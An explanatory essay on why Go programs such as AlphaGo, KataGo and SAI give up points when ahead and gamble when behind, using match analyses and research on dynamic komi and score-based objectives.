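This is a reasonable rule about the chance of winning when a program is far stronger than you, but it doesn't work for points. A professional who says that X gains one more point than Y can be right even if both moves win equally often. An's word "slack" described what a move gained, so a high win rate doesn't contradict it.

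After AlphaGo lost game four, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post, and described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs". He now thought that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but that a few were actually stupid. He also allowed that the even-looking games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of superior play.

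### Game five against AlphaGo's own numbers

Game five is the best place to compare the two views because DeepMind published AlphaGo's win rates for it. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, reported their release on September 12, six months after the match, so the commentators in March could not check their judgments against them. Gu Li, who had reportedly laughed at AlphaGo in game two, helped Fan Hui with the analysis.

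The table sets the win rates in Fan, Gu and Zhou's *Game 5* (2016) beside what commentators thought. AlphaGo was White.

| After move | AlphaGo's win rate | Commentators' view (Ormerod's unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | Even |
| 59 | Almost unchanged | Lee takes the lead |
| 68 | Above 70% | Lee ahead |
| 80 | 76% | AlphaGo catching up |
| 90 | 84% | Even again |
| 106 | 86% | AlphaGo gaining a slight advantage; soon afterwards, Lee a little ahead (British Go Association) |
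| 144 | 92% | Very close (British Go Association) |

Ormerod thought AlphaGo had only just drawn level at move 90, but AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was already five in six. Redmond told Google that the game was close throughout and that it was difficult to say when AlphaGo was ahead or behind.

However, "close" and "92%" can both be right. In the bell-curve model from earlier, the chance of winning depends on the expected margin divided by the spread. Suppose AlphaGo's expected lead stayed at 2.5 points for the whole game. Its chance of winning would still rise as the spread fell, from 56% with a spread of 17 points to 76% at 3.5 points and 92% at 1.8 points.

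A spread of 3.5 points is probably too small for move 80, with 200 moves left, so AlphaGo's estimated lead in the middle game was probably larger than 2.5 points. But the example shows why someone counting territory throughout the game could see little change. Commentators who called the game close may have been right. The view that Lee was ahead is harder to defend, unless AlphaGo's estimates were badly off.

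### The group that died

AlphaGo's biggest apparent mistake of the game came in a fight it had started in the lower right with move 48. (Fan's commentary shows the board from the other side, so he calls this area the left.) Many live commentators had found a strong continuation for AlphaGo, which was playing White, and if its stones had escaped, it would almost certainly have won. Instead it exchanged move 58 for Lee's move 59, and its group died.

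Redmond estimated the loss at about 5 points, which he didn't think was fatal. He speculated that AlphaGo had missed the "tombstone squeeze", a capturing technique. People learn to recognize it as a pattern, but working it out from scratch requires reading a long sequence of moves. Ormerod added that moves 48 to 58 had wasted ko threats and aji.

Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo's win rate had barely changed. He wrote that the choice was foolish from the human point of view, but that White was by no means behind on the whole board.

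AlphaGo's steady win rate makes Redmond's explanation less likely. If its estimate had depended on those stones living and its search had then found the squeeze, the win rate should have dropped. However, the steady win rate doesn't show that the sacrifice was sound.

A missed opportunity would not lower AlphaGo's estimated win rate, because the estimate never included a win that the search hadn't found. The win rates fit this explanation well. If the search had found an immediate win, the win rate should have risen sharply before move 58, and AlphaGo should have played the winning move. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game.

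AlphaGo did get something for the dead stones. At move 60 it attached a stone to Lee's position at the top right. Earlier in the game this would have failed, because Lee, playing Black, had a strong counterattack. Now AlphaGo could answer that counterattack with a forcing move that threatened to revive the dead stones. In Fan's diagram, White connects them along the edge and Black loses the outside stones. Lee therefore couldn't use the counterattack, and by move 68 AlphaGo had a large profit and a strong wall, with Black sealed into the corner.

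Fan suggests this may have been the compensation AlphaGo was playing for, but it may also have been a lucky consequence. The win rate rose from 56% to above 70% between moves 26 and 68, but AlphaGo also rated several of Lee's moves in that stretch poorly, so we can't credit the whole rise to the sacrifice.

The commentary also uses AlphaGo's own estimates to evaluate its moves, so it can't show that the program judged the lower right correctly. Hassabis, who had access to the estimates, said after the game that AlphaGo had caught up after what commentators called an early mistake, which suggests that it had not been ahead all along.

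The late endgame is much less open to dispute. By move 144, AlphaGo's planned sequence led to only a small winning margin. Fan says the last major exchange ended at move 180, with Black still a few points behind. Lee resigned after move 280, about 2.5 points behind, when only half-point moves remained. AlphaGo played some imprecise small moves, such as move 264, which Spight criticized, but it had no large lead to lose. An singled out moves 154, 186 and 194 as particularly strong.

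### "Slack, therefore ahead"

By game five, people were reading AlphaGo's moves as signs of its win rate, taking aggressive moves to mean it was losing and slack moves to mean it was winning. Irpan, who had encouraged this sort of thinking after game two, now warned that there was some correlation, but far from a clear-cut one.

A slack-looking move is evidence that the program is well ahead, but a careful count of the board should still matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program plays such a move on 20% of its endgame turns when it is well ahead and on 5% when the game is close. For a viewer who thought the two situations equally likely, one slack-looking move raises the probability that the program is well ahead to 80%. For a professional who has counted the board and put that probability at 20%, the same move raises it only to 50%.

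Programs like AlphaGo also play strange moves when they are losing badly. If they do this on 20% of turns, as often as they play slack moves when far ahead, a slack-looking move is good evidence that the game isn't close but no evidence about who is winning.

A strong amateur called macelee saw both kinds of move in about 30 games against other Go programs, which he described in July 2016 in Uberdude's thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. He wrote that the programs gave up points easily when they were ahead, and that Crazy Stone played insane moves once macelee had a comfortable lead. He concluded that the programs were very weak in the endgame.

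Lightvector asked whether the programs' habit of giving up points that didn't matter was misleading macelee. But macelee had an example in which the lost points did matter. Zen, playing the professional Li Yuanqun with a two-stone advantage, led for most of the game and lost because of one silly endgame move.

Spight had a more general doubt. He replied to lightvector that nobody had shown that choosing moves by their rollout results loses fewer endgames than always playing the largest move, which is itself a flawed strategy.

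Lightvector agreed, but he had rarely seen a strong program lose a won game this way against an equal opponent. He said that rollouts in the best programs played like a mediocre amateur who was moving at top speed and occasionally clicked on the wrong point. A program that is ahead therefore reinforces the territory it needs until even that player could defend it, and gives up the surplus points. This looks silly but usually works, unless the program has misjudged what it already has.

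Lightvector advised judging a program mainly by the moves it makes while either side could still win. By that standard, the shoulder hit in game two counts heavily in AlphaGo's favor, and move 167 hardly counts if AlphaGo was already well ahead. The dead group in game five counts against AlphaGo, because the game was still open and a better move was probably available.

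## When AlphaGo was behind or misjudged its chances

AlphaGo's objective makes it play carefully when ahead but recklessly when behind. A losing player needs something unexpected to happen, so AlphaGo will give up points to make the result less certain. The best-known case is the fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's only loss in thirteen formal match games.

### Why a losing player should gamble

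The bell-curve model covers a trailing player without any changes. The expected margin μ is now negative, and the chance of winning is still Φ(μ/σ):

| | Expected margin μ | Spread σ | μ/σ | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | −4 | 2 | −2 | 2% |
| Gamble | −8 | 8 | −1 | 16% |

The gamble doubles the expected loss but wins seven times as often as the quiet move. A player who is behind can give up as many points to add a little uncertainty as a player equally far ahead can give up to remove it. When the gamble fails, the player loses by more than they would have with the quiet move, as described in the second half of Coulom's heading "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot".

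Professionals gamble too, as Lee did when he complicated the third game. But the gamble gives a 16% chance of winning only if its result is really uncertain, as with an invasion that neither player can read to the end. A threat with one obvious answer might work quite often against a beginner, but a professional will find the answer every time, and the player will still be 8 points behind.

### Game four

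AlphaGo played Black, and the first 11 moves were the same as in game two. Lee took territory along the edges and in the corners, let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence in the center and at the top, and then invaded it. Redmond thought Lee had been trying this strategy since game two without success (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). By move 77, commentators had started to think Lee was losing again.

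Lee's move 78 was a wedge at L11, between black stones at K11 and M11. Gu Li called it a divine move. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis told BBC radio that AlphaGo had given a vanishingly small probability to Lee playing there. AlphaGo's search spends little time on moves with a very low prior probability, which explains why it hadn't prepared for the wedge. But this doesn't explain its bad reply, because once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo could use its whole search to look for an answer.

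AlphaGo answered at K10, which was a mistake. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well and only realized its error at move 87. He then clarified that he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87" (Domonoske, *After 3 Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer*).

Lee's wedge, the "divine move", may not have worked. Redmond went through the game carefully and became convinced that it didn't. In a reply to apetresc's *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), Uberdude noted that Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee couldn't make it work in their commentary if Black answered correctly. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation. If they are right, AlphaGo was ahead when Lee played the wedge, and 70% was a fair estimate of its chances until it chose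 K10.

AlphaGo then began to play strange moves. At move 87 it played Q9, and Lee answered directly below at Q8. AlphaGo continued along the same row with R9 at move 89, S9 at move 93 and T9, on the right edge of the board, at move 101. Meanwhile, Lee captured a stone at P8. Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go, could see that one of AlphaGo's moves in this stretch was awful.

Ormerod thought Lee was ahead by move 92. An put the final losing move later, at 105, so he thought AlphaGo could still have saved the game after most of the damage was done. AlphaGo played well again between moves 131 and 141, but at move 161 it made another hopeless threat, at A12, which Lee answered at A11. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

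### Why the moves were so bad

One possible cause is saturation, this time near 0%. Irpan had seen something similar when he tested a Monte Carlo search on tic-tac-toe. When the opponent had two ways to complete a line, the program blocked neither and made two in a row elsewhere, because its only chance was that the opponent would miss both.

Saturation doesn't explain game four very well, though. AlphaGo resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and it played on for 93 moves after the estimate dropped sharply. Unless DeepMind applied the resignation rule only late in the game, the estimate stayed above 20% during those moves, which is high enough for good and bad moves to get clearly different estimates.

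In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) gives a better explanation. He singles out moves 87 and 161 as threats that the opponent can easily refute and that either lose points or use up future opportunities. AlphaGo's search finds the refutation, but it also tries continuations in which the opponent plays elsewhere and the threat succeeds. The search averages all these results, so the threat looks better than it is.

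A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this can mislead the program. Suppose a quiet move wins 30% of the time. A threat leaves AlphaGo at 25% if the opponent answers it and 90% if the opponent doesn't. If the simulations ignore the threat one time in ten, the average is:

0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 90% = 31.5%

AlphaGo plays the threat, Lee answers it, and AlphaGo's chance of winning is now 25%. The next threat can look attractive for the same reason, so the losses add up.

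The same fault does much less harm when AlphaGo is ahead. Suppose the quiet move wins 90% of the time. An answered threat again lowers that by 5 percentage points, and an unanswered one can raise it by at most 10. The threat would have to go unanswered in more than one in three simulations before AlphaGo rated it above the quiet move. In the losing position, one in 13 was enough. AlphaGo could have had this weakness in every game and shown it clearly only in the one where it fell behind.

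More searching helps because the search gradually shifts most of its visits to the opponent's best reply, but it doesn't improve the crude replies in the rollouts. Kierulf thought the value network would rate the position as worse after the exchange, but that rating can't override the rollout results. He suggested treating the reply to a threat as a yes-or-no decision and using the value of the best answer instead of an average.

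9to5Google quotes an explanation from Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University. He wrote that when all reasonable moves have a low chance of winning, AlphaGo tends towards moves that turn the game around unless the opponent replies at exactly the right point. Such moves are sound gambles when the right point is hard to find, but it was easy to find at moves 87 and 161.

The players inside AlphaGo's simulations were much weaker than the full program, and they answered such threats wrongly. Irpan instead blames the lack of an opponent model, since a person would have known that Lee wouldn't fall for the threats, but AlphaGo could only evaluate moves by playing against itself. This isn't quite right, because the full AlphaGo wouldn't have fallen for them either.

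The third possible cause is the horizon effect. A search looks only so many moves ahead and has to estimate what happens after that. If AlphaGo is about to lose some stones, it can first make a threat that the opponent must answer. This exchange delays the loss by two moves, perhaps past the end of the search, where the estimate may count the stones as safe. The threat then appears to save the stones, even if it loses points. This could have happened in game four, but confirming it would require AlphaGo's search records. Irpan expected that even DeepMind would find only reasonable theories.

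### What DeepMind found

After the game, Hassabis told reporters that the team wasn't sure what had happened and would analyze it back in Britain, according to The Korea Times (2017). Silver said AlphaGo might have holes in its knowledge because it learned for itself. In a statement quoted by beSUCCESS, he added that such holes are hard to find through internal testing alone, which was one reason to play Lee.

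Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, discussed the game at Leiden University on June 29, 2016. Yoyoma posted notes on the talk in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover. Huang's slide listed two possible explanations, each with a question mark. The answer to Lee's wedge may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions. Huang said the newest version answered the wedge correctly. Yoyoma understood that the team had mostly trained it more.

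Both explanations cover the mistake at move 79, but not why AlphaGo played so badly from move 87. A program that answers the wedge correctly might still make hopeless threats when it falls behind for another reason. AlphaGo Zero later dropped rollouts, which were one suspected cause.

### What the win probability measures

AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from self-play, so a 70% estimate in a game against Lee Sedol means that a player like AlphaGo would win about seven times in ten from that position against a copy of itself, not against Lee. The rollouts estimate how often a crude but very fast player would beat its own copy.

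Even as a forecast of self-play, the network's win estimate is reliable only for the kinds of position that self-play produces. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance of winning in a rare type of position where the true figure is 20%. On its scale from −1 to +1, that is 0.4 instead of −0.6, which adds 1 to the squared error for that position. If one training position in 100,000 is of this type, the mistake adds only 0.00001 to the average error, which was 0.234 for AlphaGo Fan. A training set of 30 million positions would contain about 300 examples of this type. The network can therefore be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about a position like the one after Lee's wedge.

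AlphaGo's chances also depend on its opponent. Against a weaker player, they are usually better than it estimates, so it may resign too early. They are worse than it estimates against a stronger player or one who knows its blind spots.

A half-point lead is completely safe if only neutral points remain, but with a hundred moves to go, a small lead is only as safe as the program's reading of every group on the board. A few spare points will save the game if the program has miscounted a border by a point, which is the argument for keeping a reserve, but not if it has misjudged a group worth 40 points. Adding a stone to that group would help far more, but the program has no reason to do so if it rates the group as safe.

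### Beating KataGo in positions it rated as won

Lee found a weakness in AlphaGo during a game. Tony Wang and other researchers searched for weaknesses systematically, by training a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program found one that people could also learn to exploit, which Lantz discusses with Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer.

The weakness involves a group that surrounds an enemy group. In Go, a group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, can't be captured, because the opponent can only fill one at a time. *The weakness of AI Go programs*, by the programmer Bram Cohen, shows a position where the surrounding group and the group inside it have one eye each. The surrounding group is in danger, but the program rates the position as good, so it keeps playing elsewhere until it loses the whole region.

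The search can miss the danger because the network's favorable evaluation directs it to other parts of the board, even though search is well suited to working out whether stones can be captured. Cohen adds that a person can count the space around each group separately and combine the results. The program has to search through the same local moves in many orders, and it has no way to use a local calculation in its overall judgment.

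The wins against KataGo are evidence that a network's win probability can itself be wrong. A network can be far stronger than any person in ordinary games and still estimate a very high chance of winning from a position where an amateur who knows the trick can beat it. KataGo didn't lose these games by ignoring the margin, because it takes points into account when it chooses moves. A larger lead would rarely have helped either, because the captured groups were so big.

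Another exploit Cohen describes is closer to a miscount. The program sometimes passes as if the score were settled, even though it would lose if the opponent also passed and ended the game. He thinks programmers could easily fix this by checking who would win after two passes.

Morse told Lantz in 2026 that the best-known attack no longer works, because KataGo's developers trained it on the positions it had misjudged. He believes many other weak spots exist but are harder for people to understand. Cohen doubts that patches can solve the underlying problem, since he sees these exploits as extreme examples of a general limitation. The two views are compatible, because training on known failures removes them without revealing how many others are left.

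### Handicap games

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before White's first move. Even an accurate self-play estimate is then misleading, because the players aren't equally strong.

Before AlphaGo, programs needed about three or four extra stones against professionals, according to slides from the University of Alberta. A program with that advantage starts with an estimated chance of winning close to 100% and may give up points from the beginning. These losses seem harmless because a copy of the program couldn't overturn the lead, but a much stronger professional might. For this reason, some programmers, including Kierulf in SmartGo, used dynamic komi in handicap games.

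By contrast, a program that gives the handicap starts with an estimated chance of winning close to 0%, even if it will probably win. DeepMind reported that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee won more than half its games against the version that beat Fan Hui while giving it a handicap of three or four stones. This was surprising after AlphaGo's play in game four, and Huang said the team used no special method for handicap games.

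Starting far behind evidently didn't ruin AlphaGo's play, but the test may have been easier than a game against a person. The older AlphaGo also ignored the margin, so it could have helped the newer one by giving up points while ahead.

The most prominent recent example is a three-game match in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received two handicap stones, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* reports that Shin started the deciding game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% win rate.

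In the bell-curve model, those figures imply a spread of about 8 points. They also imply that White wins one game in a hundred, which is clearly too low against human players. Morse says that FineArt, another top program, wins around 90% of its casual fast games against professionals at the same handicap. If the spread were still 8 points, the professionals would have to lose about 29 points in an average game to produce that win rate. KataGo's estimate leaves out most of that loss because it assumes that Black plays as well as KataGo.

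Shin lost the first game. According to Morse, KataGo's odd third move led Shin to expect tricks. He played too defensively, then tried to make up for it and started a fight in the center, which he lost.

In the second game, Shin set out to protect his lead. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he chose a very long, well-studied opening sequence to use up space on the board early, which left KataGo fewer places to catch up. At one point in the middle game he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5, so he gave up only 7 of his 18.5 points. Morse thinks he gave up some of those deliberately, to simplify the game.

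Shin, not KataGo, played the safe moves, for the same reason AlphaGo did when it was ahead. The conditions also favored him, because he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns.

KataGo has a mode for giving a handicap. As Morse describes it, the developers trained KataGo in games where one side could search more than the other. The side with more search learned to play aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. In this mode, the win probability measures the chance of beating a weaker player rather than an equal, so some gambles that would fail against a copy of KataGo become sound.

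Morse believes that the organizers turned this mode down for the match, and that KataGo might have won the second game with it. If he is right, KataGo did too little to provoke errors that Shin might have made, which is the reverse of AlphaGo's mistake in game four of relying on errors that Lee would never make.

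## Go programs made to value points

KataGo, unlike AlphaGo, takes points into account when it chooses a move. Programmers have tried several ways to make a Go program do this, and each attempt also tests the explanation for AlphaGo's slack moves. If AlphaGo gave up points because they made no difference to its objective, a similar program should keep them once its objective includes them. It should still give up points for safety if winning counts for far more than the margin in its objective.

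### Dynamic komi

The oldest remedy is to change the komi in the program's calculations without changing its objective. *MCTS se sdílením informací*, Petr Baudiš's master's thesis on his open-source Go program Pachi, lists this method, called dynamic komi, among those that improved Pachi's results against other programs.

Suppose Black's rollouts end with an average lead of 20 points and a spread of 8. Under the bell-curve model, Black wins 99.4% of them. A move that wastes two points lowers this to 98.8%, so the program has to detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points. If the program adds 20 points to the komi, Black wins 50% of the rollouts after the better move and 40% after the wasteful one, a difference 16 times as large. Random variation in the measured win rates is also about five times as large near 50%, so the difference is about three times as large relative to that variation.

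In a reply to Baudiš, Althöfer quotes his statement that Monte Carlo tree search tends to give "unstable and unreasonable results" in positions with an extreme advantage or disadvantage, because the signal-to-noise ratio is low.

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes two rules Baudiš used to set the komi. The first multiplies the average score of recent rollouts by a fraction that is high early in the game and low near the end, then adds the result to the komi. The second uses only the win rate. The program raises the komi by a point if Black is winning more than 50% of the rollouts and lowers it by a point if Black is winning less than 45%.

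SmartGo used dynamic komi when it was behind. Kierulf says the program changes the komi until it has a good chance of winning, then plays moves that would win with that komi. With the real komi, these moves lose by a few points, but they are sensible, and the program may get back into a winning position if the opponent makes a mistake. This avoids the hopeless threats that AlphaGo made in game four.

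Dynamic komi stops a program that is ahead from wasting points, but it also stops it from playing safe. The program treats a won game as even, and in the bell-curve model, reducing uncertainty in an even game doesn't change the chance of winning. If the program keeps its win rate just below 50%, it even slightly favors uncertainty.

### One network for many komi values

A program that relies on rollouts can change the komi easily, because it only has to score each finished game differently. AlphaGo's value network was harder to adapt, since DeepMind had trained it only for a komi of 7.5.

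Zen had the same limitation, which affected its game against the Chinese professional Mi Yuting in March 2017. The komi was 6.5, but Zen's network assumed 7.5, and Zen lost. One of its programmers then proposed scoring the rollouts with a komi of 5.5, so that the two errors would roughly cancel.

Wu and colleagues built a network that estimates the win rate for 41 komi values at once, from −12.5 to 27.5. They call it multi-labelled because each training game provides a result for each value. If Black finishes 3 points ahead on the board, the game counts as a Black win for every komi below 3 and a loss for every komi above 3. AlphaGo used only the result for 7.5. Together, the 41 results record the score if it is within that range.

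For one position, the network gave Black these chances of winning:

| Komi | Black's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 51.2% |
| 4.5 | 51.1% |
| 5.5 | 42.4% |
| 6.5 | 42.4% |
| 7.5 | 34.0% |
| 8.5 | 33.9% |

The values come in pairs because Black's lead under area scoring is almost always odd. The network learned this from the results alone.

The program then uses these estimates to choose a komi before each move. If its win rate with the real komi is between 45% and 55%, it leaves the komi alone. Otherwise it finds the nearest komi that brings the win rate back within that range, or as close to it as possible. In the table this is 4.5, three points below the real komi. (The program averages the network's estimates with win rates from rollouts, but the example ignores the rollouts.)

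The program doesn't make the whole change. It multiplies the change by a rate that falls as the game goes on:

komi used = real komi + rate × (balancing komi − real komi)

rate = 1 / (1 + exp(8 × (i/361 − 0.45)))

Here i is the number of the move. The rate falls like this:

| Move | Share of the komi change applied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 150 | 57% |
| 200 | 30% |
| 250 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |

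At move 100, the program would use a komi of 7.5 − 0.8 × 3 = 5.1. At move 250 it would use about 7.1, almost the real komi.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in their program CGI by playing it against an older version. They ran 250 games for each setting, with one second per move. In the handicap games, the newer version played White and gave the older one extra stones.

| Handicap | Wins without dynamic komi | Wins with the new method |
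|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

Luck could explain the gain in even games and perhaps those at one and two stones, but it probably doesn't explain the gains at three and four. Baudiš's simpler rule, which shifts the komi by the average rollout score, did about as well overall. His rule based on the win rate didn't help. Changing the komi by one point at a time was too slow for a value network, whose estimates respond to komi much more sharply than rollouts do.

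These experiments measured wins, not slack moves, and the method probably wouldn't prevent most slack moves late in the game. If a program were 6.5 points ahead at move 250, the method would reduce its apparent lead by only about 0.8 points. On the S-shaped curve from earlier, with β = 2, wasting a point on the board would then lower its win probability by about 0.05 percentage points, whereas the earlier worked example needed a gap of 0.4 percentage points to overcome the prior.

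Fading out the komi change is still reasonable for a program that only needs to win. Its estimates are more accurate near the end of the game, and playing for an imaginary komi then could put a won game at risk.

The network was useful even without dynamic komi. A version that also predicted who would own each point of the board won 67.6% of 500 games against the ordinary network, with both programs still playing only to win.

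### How SAI restores a preference between winning moves

The 41 win rates depend on the scores of games whose players were trying to win with a komi of 7.5. If the winner wasted points, the network learns from a score that is too low. Morandin and colleagues object that scoring one finished game under many komis relies on the players learning to maximize the score. Their program, SAI, learns from games in which the komi actually changes.

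SAI is a modified version of Leela Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaGo Zero. Its network produces two numbers, α and β, in place of a single win estimate. They define the S-shaped curve from earlier, with the expected lead after komi, m, split into α + x:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (α + x)))

α is the expected lead on the board for the player to move, and x is that player's bonus points. The bonus includes komi, so it is normally 7.5 for White and −7.5 for Black. β again measures how settled the game is.

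Results at a single komi can't separate the two numbers. A 73% chance of winning could mean a lead of half a point in a nearly finished game, with β = 2, or a lead of 10 points in an open one, with β = 0.1. To tell these apart, SAI sometimes creates a branch during training. It takes a position from a training game, changes the komi to make the position even by its current estimate, and plays on from there. If the lead was really 10 points, the two sides should win about equally often. Morandin and colleagues used about one branch for every two complete games. In their earlier work on the 7 by 7 board, they couldn't estimate both numbers accurately without branching.

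Because SAI estimates the whole curve, it can avoid the flat end, where nearly every move wins. It calculates the point penalty that would make the current position even, then averages its chance of winning over every penalty from zero to that amount.

Suppose White leads by 6.5 points after komi and β is 2. One move keeps the lead at 6.5, and another lets it drop to 4.5. SAI averages over penalties from 0 to 6.5 points:

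| | Lead kept at 6.5 | Lead drops to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of winning | 99.9998% | 99.99% |
| Average over the penalties | 94.7% | 69.1% |

The gap between the two moves grows from about 0.01 to more than 25 percentage points. Most of it comes from penalties between 4.5 and 6.5 points, where White still wins with one move but loses with the other.

SAI sets the range of penalties at the current position and uses the same range throughout the search. If it chose a new range at each future position, a blunder that put it behind would give it an imaginary bonus, which would partly hide the blunder.

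Two settings, λ and μ, control the range. When both are 0, SAI uses only its real chance of winning, like AlphaGo. Raising λ moves the far end of the range towards the penalty that makes the game even, which it reaches at λ = 1. Raising μ moves the near end in the same direction, so SAI ignores the smallest penalties. When both are 1, SAI always plays as if the game were even and tries to take every point. When SAI is behind, the penalties become bonuses.

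### What happened to the slack moves

The settings change how SAI searches without changing its network, so any difference in play must come from what the search maximizes. The table gives results for SAI as White on the 9 by 9 board, averaged over three strong networks. SAI used each new setting only while its estimated chance of winning was above 50%.

| Setting | Wins against itself | Average winning margin | Wins against a weaker network | Average winning margin |
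|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Against the weaker network, which was still stronger than a strong amateur, the mildest setting gained SAI about 10 points a game without measurably reducing its wins. SAI could already have taken these points, but its usual objective barely rewarded them. Stronger settings did reduce its wins. When SAI played itself, even the mildest setting lowered its win rate by 5 percentage points as White, though not measurably as Black.

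Without the 50% limit, the greediest setting (λ and μ both at 1) cut Black's win rate in SAI's games against itself from 30% to 0.5%. Black starts slightly behind on this board, and a program that treats every position as even has no incentive to take risks when it is losing.

The researchers also asked people to look for slack moves, since larger margins don't prove that such moves had disappeared. They chose a very strong Leela Zero network for the 9 by 9 board, and it won all 200 games it played as White against the weaker SAI network. SAI's strongest network, with λ = 1 and μ = 0, had won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent. The researchers took 20 wins by each program, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs then scored the games and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner.

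| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Games with no suboptimal moves found | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Average winning margin | 6.3 | 16.0 |

Leela Zero was much stronger than SAI with this setting, winning 359 of 400 games, so the stronger program made more of the moves that looked weak. This supports the explanation based on the objective and counts against the idea that such programs play the endgame badly. The comparison is limited because the two networks were trained differently and an amateur may not recognize a subtle safe move. The experiments that changed only SAI's settings don't have these problems, and their margins changed in the same direction.

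SAI also played two matches against people in May 2019. It beat Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese professional, 3–0 with a komi of 7.5. Against the strong Korean amateur Oh Chimin, it gave up another two points of komi after each win:

| Game | SAI's color | Komi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 7.5 | SAI won by 2.5 |
| 2 | White | 5.5 | SAI won by resignation |
| 3 | White | 3.5 | SAI won by resignation |
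| 4 | White | 1.5 | Oh won by resignation |
| 5 | Black | 13.5 | SAI won by 1.5 |

In these games, SAI maximized only its real chance of winning. If it had needed all its strength to win game one by 2.5 points, it should have lost once four points of komi were taken away. It won game three anyway, although Morandin and colleagues found that Oh had missed a winning sequence.

A real handicap can lead this kind of program to take points without any change to its objective. Oh began game four by repeating his moves from game three, but SAI replied differently at move 16 because two points less komi changed its evaluation of the position.

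### Why programs don't simply maximize the score

Rewarding the final score seems simpler than averaging over imaginary penalties, and it would work for a perfect player. Go has no element of chance, so if a win is possible, the highest score a perfect player can force is above zero. A perfect player who maximized the score would therefore win every winnable game.

Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) tested this on an imperfect program in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*. In the first version of the paper, they trained a 9 by 9 program to predict the final score, using the same training process as for SAI. After 200,000 training games, it was still rated about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a gap at which it would win fewer than one game in 5,000. More training seemed unlikely to help, since a larger network brought no real improvement over the last 400,000 games.

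A strong amateur who studied the program's style noticed that it couldn't sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning. Using the raw score as the goal therefore removes the reason for pointless slack moves, but it also removes safe moves, and that loss outweighs the benefit.

The revised paper's explanation matches the bell-curve model. A program's imperfect estimates leave the final score uncertain, and a player who maximizes the average score ignores that uncertainty.

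Averaging scores in the search also brings back the problem of the early Monte Carlo programs. Morandin and colleagues point out that a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a very likely half-point win.

### KataGo's score utility

KataGo keeps the reward for winning and adds a smaller one for points. KataGo's author, David Wu, is the lightvector of the earlier forum debates, where he argued that correcting a program's misjudgments mattered more than stopping its slack moves. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020), Wu says he added the reward for points to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for playing handicap games, and he doesn't give playing strength as a reason.

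KataGo's search maximizes the sum of two utilities, numbers that measure how good a result is. If x is the final margin:

u_win = +1 if x is above zero, −1 if x is below zero

u_score = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The coefficient c sets how much points count. The scale b is the width of the board (19 on a full-sized board), and x₀ is the center of the curve. The arctangent rises steadily near the center and flattens far from it. The fraction in front keeps u_score between −c and +c.

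With c = 0.5, b = 19 and x₀ = 0, the results are:

| Final margin | Winning utility | Score utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by 10 | 1 | 0.154 | 1.154 |
| Win by 0.5 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| Loss by 0.5 | −1 | −0.008 | −1.008 |
| Loss by 10 | −1 | −0.154 | −1.154 |

Winning by 10 points instead of 0.5 adds about 0.15 to the program's total utility, compared with about 2 for winning by 0.5 instead of losing by 0.5. The score utility can never change by more than 1, however many points are at stake.

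This limit solves the earlier problem of choosing between move A, which wins 90% of the time and wins or loses by 1 point, and move B, which wins 80% of the time and wins or loses by 10. The total utility is about 0.81 for A and 0.69 for B, so KataGo picks A, while a program that averages scores would pick B.

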